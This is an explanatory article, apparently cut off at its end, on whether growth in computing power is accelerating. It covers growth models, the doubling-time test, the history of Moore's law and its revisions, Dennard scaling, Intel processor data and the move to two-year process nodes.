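# Is Growth in Computing Power Accelerating? The Record from the First Transistors to 2026

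## What is measured, and what compounding means

Computing power is the rate at which machines carry out elementary operations, such as adding or comparing two numbers. It has risen since mechanical calculators, through vacuum tubes and transistors. Engineers usually describe the rise as a constant percentage a year or, equivalently, a fixed doubling time. This is called compound, or exponential, growth. A familiar example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, usually every two years.

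Some writers, most famously the inventor Ray Kurzweil, make the stronger claim that the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. In some versions, growth becomes infinitely fast at a particular date, a "singularity" in the mathematical sense. Whether the record supports any of this depends on which quantity is measured and how compounding is defined.

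### Transistors, chips and operations per second

A transistor is an electronic switch in which a voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. Small groups of transistors perform logical operations, such as outputting a 1 only if both inputs are 1, and larger groups add and multiply. A chip is a piece of silicon on which a manufacturer makes many transistors and the wiring between them at once. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had about 2,250 transistors, and Nvidia's Rubin, an AI processor of 2026, has 336 billion.

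A processor works in step with a clock, a signal that ticks at a steady rate. Clock speed is the number of ticks per second, so a 3-gigahertz processor ticks three billion times a second. A faster clock gets more work out of the same circuit, but a second circuit working beside the first does so too, and clock speed misses that. Scientific and AI computing therefore use floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s, where one operation is a single sum or multiplication on numbers with a decimal point. For a whole chip:

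FLOP/s = arithmetic units × operations per unit per tick × ticks per second

A chip with 10,000 arithmetic units, each completing two operations per tick at 2 gigahertz, has a speed of 40 trillion FLOP/s.

That figure is an upper limit. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, added up the advertised maximum for every chip in a machine. The TOP500 list, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, gives both the theoretical peak and the speed each machine reaches on a standard test program called Linpack. According to *Green HPC* (2024), the top machine's measured speed has fallen over the years as a share of its peak, partly because the machines have become more complex. A series of peak speeds can therefore overstate the growth in usable speed.

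### The measures people confuse

Arguments about whether computing is speeding up often switch from one quantity to another. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, traced this switch in the law itself. It started as a statement about components on a chip, had become one about processor power by the early 1990s, and later in that decade became one about computing power at a fixed cost. These arguments involve at least seven quantities.

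| Measure | Usual unit | One way to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | count | use more silicon per chip |
| Transistor density | transistors per square millimetre | make each transistor smaller |
| Speed of one processor | ticks or operations per second | run the clock faster, or add arithmetic units |
| Energy efficiency | operations per joule | lower the voltage |
| Price-performance | operations per second per dollar | make chips more cheaply |
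| Total installed capacity | FLOP/s over all machines | buy more machines |
| What AI systems can do | test scores, length of task | improve the training method |

These measures can grow at different rates. Rubin's transistor count, for example, covers several pieces of silicon in one package, which raises the count without raising the density. Rieber showed in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that clock speed left its exponential path in 2004, while transistors per chip and computations per dollar stayed on theirs into the 2010s. Prices can also change for reasons unrelated to engineering. Hard drives became more expensive for a while after floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011.

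### Four kinds of growth

Let x be any of these quantities, x0 its value at the start, and t the time in years.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year: x = x0 + a·t. As a percentage of an ever larger total, that amount shrinks.

Under compound growth, a quantity increases by the same percentage every year and follows x = x0·2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time. The yearly growth rate r and the doubling time determine each other, since T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r). According to *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), a bank account growing at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, an economy growing at 3% doubles in about 23, and doubling every 18 months means growing by roughly 60% a year. A quantity growing at 40% a year doubles in 2.06 years, close to the two-year doubling in the usual statement of Moore's law.

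In double exponential growth, the exponent grows exponentially: x = x0·exp[(g/b)·(exp(b·t) − 1)], where g is the initial growth rate and b is the rate at which the growth rate increases. The growth rate rises without limit, but x is finite at every date.

Hyperbolic growth follows dx/dt = k·x^(1+e), where e is a number above zero, not the base of natural logarithms. If e were zero, the equation would describe compound growth. When e is even slightly above zero, each doubling takes less time than the last by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The quantity reaches infinity at t = 1/(e·k·x0^e), where x0 is its value at t = 0.

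In this illustration, all four cases start at 1 with an initial growth rate of 40% a year. In the double exponential case, that rate doubles every 20 years. The hyperbolic case uses e = 0.1.

| Kind of growth | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| Compound | 29 | 837 | 24,200 |
| Double exponential | 56 | 16,500 | 51 million |
| Hyperbolic | 60 | 71,400 | infinite from year 29.7 |

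In the hyperbolic row, the first doubling takes just under two years and each later one takes about 7% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 29.7 years. Doubling e to 0.2 would shorten that to 15 years. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) concluded from a range of such models that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

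In the ten-year column, the double exponential and the hyperbola differ by only about 8%, which noisy historical data could easily hide. Twenty years later, the double exponential has reached 51 million and the hyperbola no longer has a value. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, found the same problem in real data on storage, bandwidth and computing speed. Their candidate curves were close together over the years with observations and diverged widely beyond them. They also pointed out that no physical quantity can reach infinity, so a hyperbola that fits the past implies that the trend will break before the date when the formula becomes infinite.

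Rising percentages do not by themselves imply such a date. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on AI systems that help build better AI systems, gives the example of a quantity that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, the quantity would grow roughly as exp(0.05·t²), with t in months, and would never become infinite. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), on eight centuries of small-arms technology, presents the same form of growth as the simplest model of a rising growth rate and the double exponential as a steeper alternative.

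### Two readings of one sentence

"The rate of improvement is compounding" can mean that capability grows by a constant percentage each year. The absolute gain then rises every year because the same percentage applies to a larger base. At 40% a year, a quantity that starts at 1 gains 0.4 in its first year and 11.6 in its eleventh, while its doubling time stays at 2.06 years. The sentence can also mean that the percentage itself grows, say from 40% to 45% to 50%. Only this second pattern is acceleration, and it shortens the doubling time.

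Steady compound growth looks like acceleration on a chart with linear axes, because recent years dwarf everything before them. In *What Next?*, his 1999 list of research goals, the computer scientist Jim Gray observed that if storage doubles every 18 months, the next 18 months will add as much storage as all of history before them. Under steady compounding this is true at any date, so it is not evidence that the pace of growth has changed.

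Loose use of "exponential" adds to the confusion. Rieber recounts that Tuomi denied that computing had followed exponential trends in the strict sense, and Kurzweil responded by comparing a 1967 computer with a far cheaper and faster recent one. The comparison shows enormous improvement, which Tuomi had not disputed, but two points in time cannot show whether the percentage growth rate was constant between them.

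### The doubling-time test

Determining whether growth is accelerating takes at least three data points, so that doubling times can be compared across successive periods. For a quantity that goes from x1 to x2 over n years, the doubling time is T = n·ln 2 / ln(x2/x1). If T stays constant, the quantity compounds at a constant rate. If T shrinks, growth is accelerating, and if T lengthens, growth is slowing.

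World population shows how doubling times can reveal changes in the rate of growth. University of Maryland's *World Population Growth* lists 1.6 billion people in 1900, 2.5 billion in 1950, 6 billion in 1999 and 7 billion in 2012. At those rates, population doubled every 78 years from 1900 to 1950, every 39 years from 1950 to 1999, and every 58 years after that. Growth accelerated and then slowed, which is easy to miss in the steep curve of the totals. For computing, Gray reported that performance per dollar doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year since then, the pattern acceleration would produce.

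The same test can be done by eye on a logarithmic chart, where equal vertical distances represent equal multiples. Compound growth appears as a straight line. Acceleration bends the line upward, and a slowdown or linear growth bends it towards the horizontal.

The most common mistake is to measure growth over too short a period, because almost any curve looks straight over a few years and the choice of starting year can determine the slope. Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in leading AI supercomputers grew 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, and they warned that including earlier systems would probably lower the figure. For example, the largest chip count in their leading group rose from 27,648 in January 2019 (Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory) to 200,000 in March 2025 (xAI's Colossus), doubling every two years or slightly more. But the Chinese machine Tianhe-2 already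 had 48,000 chips in 2013, though much weaker ones, and starting the count there gives a doubling time of nearly six years.

Changing the measure can also change the apparent growth rate. During the same years, AI training moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit ones. Shorter numbers need less circuitry, so a chip can process more of them per second, and a series that always uses the fastest available format jumps at each switch. Even when a series keeps to one format, its growth rate depends on which format that is. Pilz and colleagues cite yearly improvement in AI chips of 1.28-fold at 32 bits and 1.38-fold at 16.

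The abilities of AI systems are even harder to measure because there is no agreed unit. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating. But Forethought notes that Elo is the logarithm of an underlying playing strength, and that strength has grown exponentially. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes on half its attempts. This could go to infinity merely because a system had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. Upward curvature in such a series is therefore weaker evidence than curvature in transistors or operations per joule, where doubling has a plain meaning.

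A single break in the growth rate can look like continuous acceleration. Suppose a quantity grows 20% a year for decades and 60% a year after some event. Its doubling time drops from 3.8 years to 1.5, so comparing the two periods shows acceleration, although growth was steady within each and nothing suggests a further speed-up. Nagy and colleagues fitted both a smoothly accelerating curve and two straight segments to their data and could not reject either in favour of the other. They chose the year of the break statistically, because an analyst who picks segments by hand can support almost any conclusion. A break can also slow growth. *Green HPC* places one in the second half of 2013, when growth in the TOP500 slowed abruptly. If acceleration is continuous, the doubling time should also shrink *within* each period, which is a useful check.

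### When one measure is the product of two others

Some of the fastest-growing figures in computing reflect both better technology and larger budgets. A new machine's capacity equals its computing per dollar multiplied by its cost in dollars, and the yearly growth factors multiply in the same way. In the data of Pilz and colleagues, the speed of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year and their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold, so computing per dollar grew about 1.3-fold. The 2.5-fold growth in speed also splits into 1.6-fold growth in the number of chips and 1.6-fold growth in speed per chip.

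Growth rates multiply, so when one factor grows by 30% and another by 90%, their product grows by 147%. If the two factors double in times T1 and T2, their product doubles in time T, where 1/T = 1/T1 + 1/T2. For example, if computing per dollar doubles every 2.6 years and spending doubles every 13 months, capacity doubles in about nine months.

The product of two steadily compounding quantities also compounds steadily, but faster. It accelerates if one of the factors does, and that factor may be spending. If flat budgets began to grow 90% a year, the doubling time of capacity would fall from 2.6 years to nine months, even if chips improved no faster than before. It would return to 2.6 years once budgets stopped growing.

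A total can grow at an accelerating rate even when each of its parts grows at a constant rate. If a stock of 100 units grows 10% a year, and one unit of a new kind is added that doubles every year, the total grows 11% in the first year and 82% in the eleventh. On a logarithmic chart, the total curves upward for about a decade, then becomes nearly straight, with the slope of the faster part.

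## The first transistors and Moore's two forecasts, 1947 to 1975

Moore's law concerns the number of components on a chip, a count that starts at one in 1959. The transistor was invented twelve years earlier at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, which wanted to replace the unreliable vacuum tubes in its telephone network. On 16 December 1947, the physicists John Bardeen and Walter Brattain pressed two gold contacts, separated by about the thickness of a sheet of paper, against a piece of the semiconductor germanium. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Surface State Job*, the device amplified a signal about a hundredfold, but only when Brattain wiggled it just right. Their colleague William Shockley conceived a sturdier design, the junction transistor, in 1948, though the museum's *Inventing the Transistor* dates the first working one to 1951.

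### Printing components instead of assembling them

In the 1950s a transistor was a separate part. A manufacturer attached leads to it, sealed it in a case and tested it, and an equipment maker then wired it to other components. A machine with ten times as many transistors needed about ten times as much of this work, so building larger machines did little to reduce the cost of each component.

The solution came from Fairchild Semiconductor, which eight engineers founded in 1957 after walking out of Shockley's start-up, as the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015) recounts. Fairchild made transistors by photolithography. Its engineers coated a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive film, shone light onto it through a patterned mask, and used the pattern left in the film to control where they altered the silicon underneath. In 1959 Jean Hoerni's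 planar process kept the finished surface flat and under a protective layer of oxide, so metal wiring could run across the top. Robert Noyce used this the same year to design a complete circuit in one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments had built an integrated circuit from germanium in 1958, but he joined its parts by hand with fine wires.

The planar process treated every component on a wafer at once, so one pass cost roughly the same whether the mask held a thousand transistors or a hundred thousand. Adding a component to a chip therefore cost almost nothing, as long as the chip still worked.

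Early integrated circuits were expensive. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* reports that the engineers designing the Apollo guidance computer at MIT ordered 100 Fairchild chips in February 1962 at $43.50 each. Each chip held one logic gate made of seven components, so the price was about $6 a component. By 1965 the programme had bought some 200,000 chips at an average of $20 to $30. The American government bought every integrated circuit made in 1962 and still bought 72% of those made in 1965.

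### The cheapest size of chip

Gordon Moore was then Fairchild's director of research. He later said in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* that he had wanted to show that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap. This was far from obvious when most integrated circuits went into expensive machines such as missiles.

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) argued that at any given time there is a number of components per chip at which each component costs least. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, so for simple circuits the cost per component falls almost in inverse proportion to their number. But a single defect can ruin a chip, and a chip with more components has more places for a defect to occur, so the yield (the share of chips that work) falls. Past some point, the losses from lower yield outweigh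 the savings.

A simplified model reproduces the curve. Suppose that making and packaging a chip costs F, that the chip has n components, and that each component has a 1 in m chance of a fatal defect. About exp(−n/m) of the chips then work, and the cost per working component is

c = F / (n·exp(−n/m))

which is lowest at n = m. With F at $10 and m at 50, a component costs $1.22 on a chip of 10, 54 cents on a chip of 50, 74 cents on a chip of 100 and $2.73 on a chip of 200. If engineers halve the defect rate, the cheapest size doubles to 100 components and the cost per component halves to 27 cents. Better manufacturing thus makes larger chips worth building, and Moore's law began as a statement about how fast that cheapest size was moving.

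In 1965 Moore estimated that the cheapest size was 50 components and that it had doubled roughly every year. His graph had only five points, and he did not name the chips behind them. Laws (2019), in *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore’s Law Artifacts*, identified the likely ones from a note in Moore's handwriting that a Fairchild colleague had kept for fifty years. Four of the component counts match the graph. Laws inferred the 1963 chip, because the one in the colleague's collection had too many components to match.

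| Year | Fairchild device | Components |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | single transistor | 1 |
| 1962 | logic gate with three inputs | 7 |
| 1963 | half of a shift-register stage | about 18 |
| 1964 | flip-flop, which stores one bit | 34 |
| 1965 | decade counter | 58 |

The doubling time was 1.07 years from 1959 to 1962 and 0.98 years from 1962 to 1965. That difference is too small to be meaningful when dates are rounded to the nearest year, so the five points show steady compound growth of about 100% a year.

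Moore extended his trend line ten years to 1975 and arrived at 65,000 components, which is sixteen doublings from a single transistor (2^16 = 65,536). His cost curves gave a lower figure for 1970. They put the cheapest size that year at about 1,000 components, whereas yearly doubling from 1959 gives 2,048. In the short term, he confidently expected the rate to continue, "if not to increase". He was less certain about the longer term, though he saw no reason for the rate to change much within ten years.

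He also checked whether such a chip was physically possible. Existing techniques could place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch, so 65,000 would fit in about a quarter of a square inch. He did not expect heat to be a problem, because a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component. Smaller components could also run faster on the same power per unit of area. Robert Dennard of IBM set out the rule behind this in 1974. Moore saw no fundamental obstacle to a yield of 100% either. Manufacturers had no incentive to improve yields further, because packaging cost so much more than the silicon inside.

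### How the growth divided up by 1975

Ten years later Moore, then at Intel, which he had co-founded, reviewed the record in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). He divided the growth since 1959 into three factors that multiply together. The yearly rates below spread each factor over sixteen years.

| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Multiplied components by | Growth per year |
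|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 21% |
| Finer lines and spacing | 32 | 24% |
| Circuit and device "cleverness" | about 100 | 33% |
| All three together | about 65,000 | 100% |

He measured the first two factors. Chips had grown in area, and the lines on them had narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. The third factor is what remains after dividing 65,000 by 20 and by 32, so it includes any error in those numbers. The 65,000 was calculated by assuming yearly doubling rather than counted.

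Moore used "cleverness" to mean wasting less of the chip. In early circuits, wiring and the gaps that kept components from interfering with each other took up much of the surface. Designers had learned to fill more of the area with working components and to make each one nearly as small as the printing process allowed. Cleverness was the largest of the three contributions and the only one he expected to run out.

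The reason was a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device (CCD), in which packets of electric charge pass along a row of electrodes. The components inside the array need no contacts of their own, and the electrodes can be as close together as the printing process allows. This left little wasted space to remove, and Moore guessed that further cleverness could at most quadruple the number of components on a chip. He saw no such limit on the other two factors. Manufacturers could keep reducing defects, which would allow larger chips, and he expected no fundamental problem with printing finer lines until they reached a micrometre or less.

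Without the third factor, annual growth rates of 21% and 24% combine to 50%, a doubling about every 21 months. Moore forecast a slightly lower rate, which "might approximate a doubling every two years" by the end of the decade.

### The first revision was a slowdown

Doubling every year is growth of 100% a year, while doubling every two years is growth of 41% a year. Over ten years, the old rate multiplies the number of components by 1,024 and the new one by 32. Starting from 65,000 components in 1975, the old rate gives 67 million in 1985 and the new one gives 2.1 million.

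The first formal revision of Moore's law therefore lowered its growth rate by more than half. Readers who know only the two-year version see steady exponential growth from 1975 onwards and miss the faster growth before it. On this measure, growth slowed over the period up to the late 1970s.

Growth in chip complexity slowed almost at once, sooner than Moore had forecast. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, found that CCD memories failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, so the gains Moore expected from them never came. By the late 1970s chip complexity was doubling about every two years, as he had forecast, but from a lower level than he had predicted. For memory chips sold between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, Mollick measured a doubling of transistor density roughly every 26 months.

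The evidence for the faster rate before 1975 comes from selected chips. Moore's 1975 graph has no points between 1965 and 1968, and he said in 1979 that he could hardly find a product from those years whose complexity came close to what was possible. Mollick took this to mean that real chips had fallen below the line, though he could not find their component counts. But chips that Laws later identified were close to the line. EEJournal gives 125 components for one from 1966 and 264 for one from 1967, where yearly doubling from 1959 predicts 128 and 256. The 264 is an estimate from a photograph, though, and a colleague of Moore's had gathered the chips for slides illustrating the trend. Yearly doubling probably describes the best that manufacturers could do economically, while ordinary products lagged behind.

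In 1977 Noyce reprinted Moore's graph in *Science* under a title that no longer limited it to complex circuits, so readers could take it as a history of chips in general. Mollick traces much of the law's reputation for accuracy to this article and a similar one in *Scientific American*.

### Where "18 months" came from

Neither paper contains the 18-month doubling that many people know as Moore's law, and Moore told Scientific American in 1997, "I never said 18 months". Doubling every 18 months would mean a hundredfold increase in a decade, about three times the increase from doubling every two years.

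The 18-month doubling time comes from David House, an Intel executive, and refers to chip performance rather than the number of transistors. House expected the number of transistors to double every 24 months, and performance to double every 18 because each transistor would also switch faster. If performance is proportional to the number of transistors times their speed, these rates imply that transistor speed would double every six years, growing about 12% a year.

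People have confused the two versions ever since. When Moore credited House in a conference speech, eWeek reported House's claim as being about the number of transistors and misdated Moore's own revision to 1985. Mollick asked other authors where the 18 months came from, and none could trace it. Anyone who compares the two-year doubling time from 1975 with a later "18 months" will think growth has accelerated, when only the measure has changed.

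### From forecast to schedule

Moore's law describes what companies did, and companies also used it to decide what to do next. Historians disagree about how early this began. Moore told Mollick that he did not think anybody was planning a business around his 1975 forecast. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at Fairchild and Intel, presents the law as a tool that Moore designed to push his engineers, sell chips and beat competitors. The 1965 paper at least partly fits that view, since Moore ran research at a company that sold integrated circuits and was explaining why customers should want bigger ones.

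It is easier to show that the industry had a practical need for a shared timetable. A chipmaker cannot print finer lines until other firms supply the machines and materials, and those firms will not invest unless they expect customers to be ready. With a published rate of progress, they all know when to be ready. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Intel depended on its suppliers in this way, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national and later international roadmaps for the direction and timing of future improvements.

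Competition made the timetable hard to ignore. Moore told Scientific American that his curve was the best thing he ever did for the Japanese semiconductor industry. Each generation of memory chip held four times as much as the last, and once Japanese firms saw the pattern, they knew what to build next. Between 1976 and 1979, the Japanese government put a quarter of a billion dollars into a joint research programme with five of these firms. Mollick reports that by 1983 Japanese firms held three-quarters of the world market for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory.

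The 64K generation, with about 64,000 bits per chip, shows how this worked. American manufacturers tried to get ahead by using techniques meant for the next generation, ran into problems and came out late. Japanese firms improved their existing 16K designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. The first producers to reach high volume had the lowest costs, so latecomers had to compete with them while prices fell. Mollick argues that before foreign competition arrived, a delay among the few capable American firms would have pushed back the whole generation, but now Japanese firms took the market. A company that tried to move much faster than the curve also risked losing the market, because the extra innovation could make it late.

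A common schedule helps explain why growth stayed so steady after the 1970s. Firms on such a schedule are penalised for falling behind and have little reason to run far ahead, so the yearly growth rate tends to stay constant. This steadiness is therefore weak evidence for a natural law of technological growth, since the industry was spending heavily to maintain it. In 1997 Moore estimated that the industry spent $20 billion to $30 billion a year on research, and said that advances his engineers had once made fairly casually now took teams of PhDs.

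## Why smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper, 1974 to 2004

Moore's law describes only the number of transistors on a chip, and doubling that number would have been worth much less if it had also doubled the chip's power use. For about thirty years it mostly did not, because a smaller transistor uses less energy, and it also switches faster. Both effects follow from the physics of the metal-oxide-semiconductor field-effect transistor, or MOSFET, the type that came to dominate computing. In a MOSFET, a thin insulator separates an electrode, called the gate, from the silicon below. A voltage on the gate draws electrons into a channel under the insulator, and current then flows along the channel from one terminal to another.

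Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, described how shrinking a MOSFET changes its behavior. The Computer History Museum's *1974* lists an earlier technical report on scaling, written by Thomas Stanley in 1962. Dennard (1981) recalled that his group at IBM formed in 1970 to take advantage of expected improvements in photolithography.

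### Shrinking a transistor by a factor k

To shrink a transistor by a factor of k, engineers divide every length, including the thickness of the insulator, and every voltage by k. They also multiply the concentration of impurity atoms added to the silicon by k, so that the electrically disturbed regions at the two ends of the channel shrink in proportion. Without the extra impurities, these regions would spread under the gate, and the gate would lose control of the current.

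The rest follows step by step:

- **Area** is length times width, so it falls by k², and k² times as many transistors fit on the same chip.
- **Electric field** is voltage divided by distance. Both fall by k, so the field stays the same and electrons move at the same speed as before.
- **Current** falls by k. Each unit of channel width carries as much current as before, but the channel is k times narrower.
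- **Capacitance**, the charge a gate stores per volt, is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k.
- **Delay** is the time the current takes to charge the next gate, or capacitance × voltage / current. This gives (1/k × 1/k) / (1/k) = 1/k, so the transistor switches k times faster.
- **Power** per transistor is voltage times current, so it falls by k².
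- **Power per unit of area** does not change, because each transistor uses k² times less power and there are k² times as many of them.

The energy of one switching operation is power times delay, so it falls by a factor of k³. Each new generation of manufacturing typically made lines about 30% narrower, which makes k √2, or about 1.4.

| Quantity | Multiplied by | With k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | 2 |
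| Switching speed | k | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.5 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |
| Operations per joule | k³ | 2.8 |

A chip of unchanged size could therefore do 2.8 times as much work per second with the same power and cooling. If such a step comes every three years, operations per joule double every two years. If it comes every two years, they double every 16 months.

Dennard and his co-authors tested the rule with k = 5. They built transistors with insulators 100 nanometres thick, typical of commercial devices, and others with insulators 20 nanometres thick. When they divided the voltage and current scales by five, the curves for the two sets nearly coincided. They attributed the exact match in current to chance, because they had not measured the channel length precisely, and better data showed that electrons moved about 10% less freely in the smaller device.

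Dennard and colleagues also identified two things that do not scale, leakage current and wire delay. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the leak grows exponentially as the switching voltage falls, at a rate that depends on temperature rather than size. This leak later stopped engineers from lowering voltages further. A wire that shrinks by a factor of k in every direction has k times the resistance, so a signal takes as long to cross it as before, while the transistors at either end have become faster.

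### From the 4004 to the Pentium 4

Intel's main processors show how this worked in products. The doubling times below are based on the number of months between each chip's launch and the next. The usual count of 2,300 transistors for the 4004 is rounded.

| Processor | Launch | Transistors | Clock speed at launch | Years to double: transistors | Years to double: clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
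| 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | 0.74 MHz | | |
| 8086 | 1978 | 29,000 | 5 MHz | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 386 | 1985 | 275,000 | 16 MHz | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Pentium | 1993 | 3.1 million | 66 MHz | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Pentium 4 | 2000 | 42 million | 1,500 MHz | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Pentium 4 (Prescott) | 2004 | 125 million | 3,400 MHz | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Transistor counts grew at a steady compound rate throughout, doubling about every two years. Clock speeds grew much less regularly. Their growth rate rose in the 1990s, when their doubling time fell from 3.6 years to 1.7, and then declined.

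Dennard scaling cannot account for that burst. Between the 386 and the last Pentium 4s, lines became about 16 times narrower, so the rule predicts a clock 16 times faster, but the actual increase was about 200-fold. Part of the difference arose because manufacturers did not lower voltage as the rule required. Processors stayed at 5 volts until lines were about 0.6 micrometres wide, because other common chips used 5 volts and heat was not yet a problem. After that, voltage fell only about as fast as the square root of the line width.

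A higher voltage makes a transistor faster, but the chip runs hotter. In the ideal case, shrinking lengths by k at a fixed voltage cuts the delay by k² instead of k, and power per unit of area rises by k³ instead of staying constant. For a working processor, power per unit of area is proportional to

transistors per area × capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

From the 386 to the Pentium 4, these factors changed by 256, 1/16, 1/16 and 200, which multiply to 200. The measured increase was only about 32-fold because designers saved energy, for example by stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip, but that is still far from the constant value in Dennard's table. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) also shows chip power rising exponentially for years. Some of the growth in clock speed was therefore temporary, because it depended on chips producing more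 heat, which could only continue up to a limit.

### Transistors and design

Clocks also became faster because of changes in processor design. A processor can work like an assembly line, or pipeline, in which each instruction passes through a series of stages and a new one enters before the previous one has finished. With more stages, each does less work, so the clock can tick faster. The 386's pipeline had two stages, and Prescott's had more than thirty. If clocks had sped up only as much as logic gates did, processors would still have been running at around 500 megahertz in 2012.

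Designers also used the growing supply of transistors to do more work in each clock tick. They put fast memory, called cache, on the chip so that the processor waited less often for data. They also added circuits that start several instructions at once, run instructions out of order when one is waiting, or guess which way a program will branch and begin work on that path.

The best-known record of the combined effect is in *Computer Architecture*, the textbook by John Hennessy and David Patterson, which compares processors by how fast they run standard test programs. An earlier edition put growth at about 35% a year before the mid-1980s, driven mainly by better transistors, and about 58% a year afterwards. Later editions lowered these rates to about 25% and 52%. Thompson (2020) also gives 52% a year for 1994 to 2003. *Processor Performance Climbs Steadily*, a trade article from the mid-1990s,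 refers to a rule of thumb of 60% a year.

Growth accelerated in the mid-1980s on either pair of figures. The doubling time fell from 2.3 years to 1.5 in the earlier edition and from 3.1 to 1.7 in the later ones. Hennessy and Patterson attributed the change to design, and calculated that by 2001 it had made processors about 15 times faster than they would have been with growth of 35% a year. On the earlier edition's figures, transistors contributed 35% a year and design a further 17%, since 1.35 × 1.17 = 1.58. Transistors therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the doublings and design for about one-third.

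This split assumes that transistors would have kept delivering exactly 35% a year. Another method estimates how fast old processors would run if they were made with newer transistors. By this estimate, which covers several hundred processors, each source accounts for about half of the gains. Design and software account for a hundredfold improvement since the 386, although part of this came from compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions. Some compilers had become very good at the test programs.

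The two sources were linked. As a rough rule, a processor's performance rises with the square root of its number of transistors, so twice as many give about 1.4 times the speed. Each step in manufacturing also made gates switch 1.4 times faster, and the two gains together doubled performance. Doubling every three years is growth of 26% a year, and doubling every two years is 41%. Both are below the measured growth. Larger chips, high voltages and better compilers helped make up the difference.

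Growth in performance slowed before clock speeds stopped rising. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2021) examined the scores of Intel's desktop processors on the SPEC test programs, which include tasks such as compressing video and searching gene sequences. On the tests that use whole numbers, scores rose 58% a year from 1995 to 2000 but only 33% a year from late 2000 to late 2004. Thompson's figure of 52% for 1994 to 2003 averages the faster and slower growth together.

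### Why a smaller transistor cost less

The cost of making a transistor is its area times the cost of processing a square millimetre of working silicon. Shrinking lines by 30% halves the area, so if the cost per square millimetre stays the same, the cost of a transistor also halves.

Processing became more expensive as lines became finer, since they needed more expensive equipment. Bell and Gray (1997), in *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, observed that the price of a chip factory seemed to double with each three-year generation, but that factories made so many transistors that each one still became cheaper. Manufacturers also periodically moved to larger wafers, which spread the cost of each processing step over more chips. Flamm cites an estimate that the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose 5.5% a year from 1983 to 1998. Yields also improved, so the cost per area of usable silicon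 rose even more slowly.

With processing costs roughly constant, halving a transistor's area every three years lowers its cost by 21% a year. Memory prices fell faster than this before 1985, partly because designers made the cell that holds each bit more compact. Each memory generation also had four times the capacity of the last, although finer lines alone only doubled the number of bits that fit in a given area. Generations came every three years, so capacity doubled every 18 months. Flamm describes this as the source of a revised Moore's law, separate from David House's estimate for performance.

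### Two-year steps replace three-year steps

The industry calls each step to finer lines a process node. A new node arrived every three years on average from the late 1960s to 1993, and every two years from 1993 to 2005. This is the best-documented acceleration in the history of transistor scaling. Annual growth in transistors per unit of area rose from about 26% to 41%, ignoring improvements in layout, and the expected annual fall in the cost of a transistor went from 21% to almost 30%.

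Flamm traces the change to SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers. In the early 1990s it sponsored a roadmap intended to introduce new technology sooner and so make American firms more competitive. Chipmakers and their suppliers already shared an informal timetable based on Moore's law, and the roadmap set a formal, faster one.

The exact date is disputed. The industry's roadmaps first put the change in 1995, and editions after 2004 moved it to 1998. The economists Ana Aizcorbe, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argue for the mid-1990s, and Flamm finds their case persuasive. Part of the disagreement may come from Intel, which sped up before the rest of the industry because it had fallen behind. By Flamm's comparison, Intel adopted the 800-nanometre node in 1991, three years after the leading memory makers, and caught up with them at 250 nanometres in 1997.

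This acceleration is hard to see in transistor counts or performance. Intel's transistor counts doubled about every two years both before and after 1993. Before then, larger chips had made up for the slower arrival of new nodes. The Pentium had nearly three times the area of the 386, while the first Pentium 4 was smaller than the Pentium. Performance grew about 58% a year from the mid-1980s to 1995 in Hennessy and Patterson's older series, and 58% a year from 1995 to 2000 in Flamm's. The two series cover different processors, so comparing them could miss a small change, but a shift from three years per node to two should have been visible if nothing had offset it.

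Nodes also came at a fairly constant rate before the change and at a faster, fairly constant rate after it, so the pace increased once rather than accelerating continuously.

### Falling prices and shrinking margins

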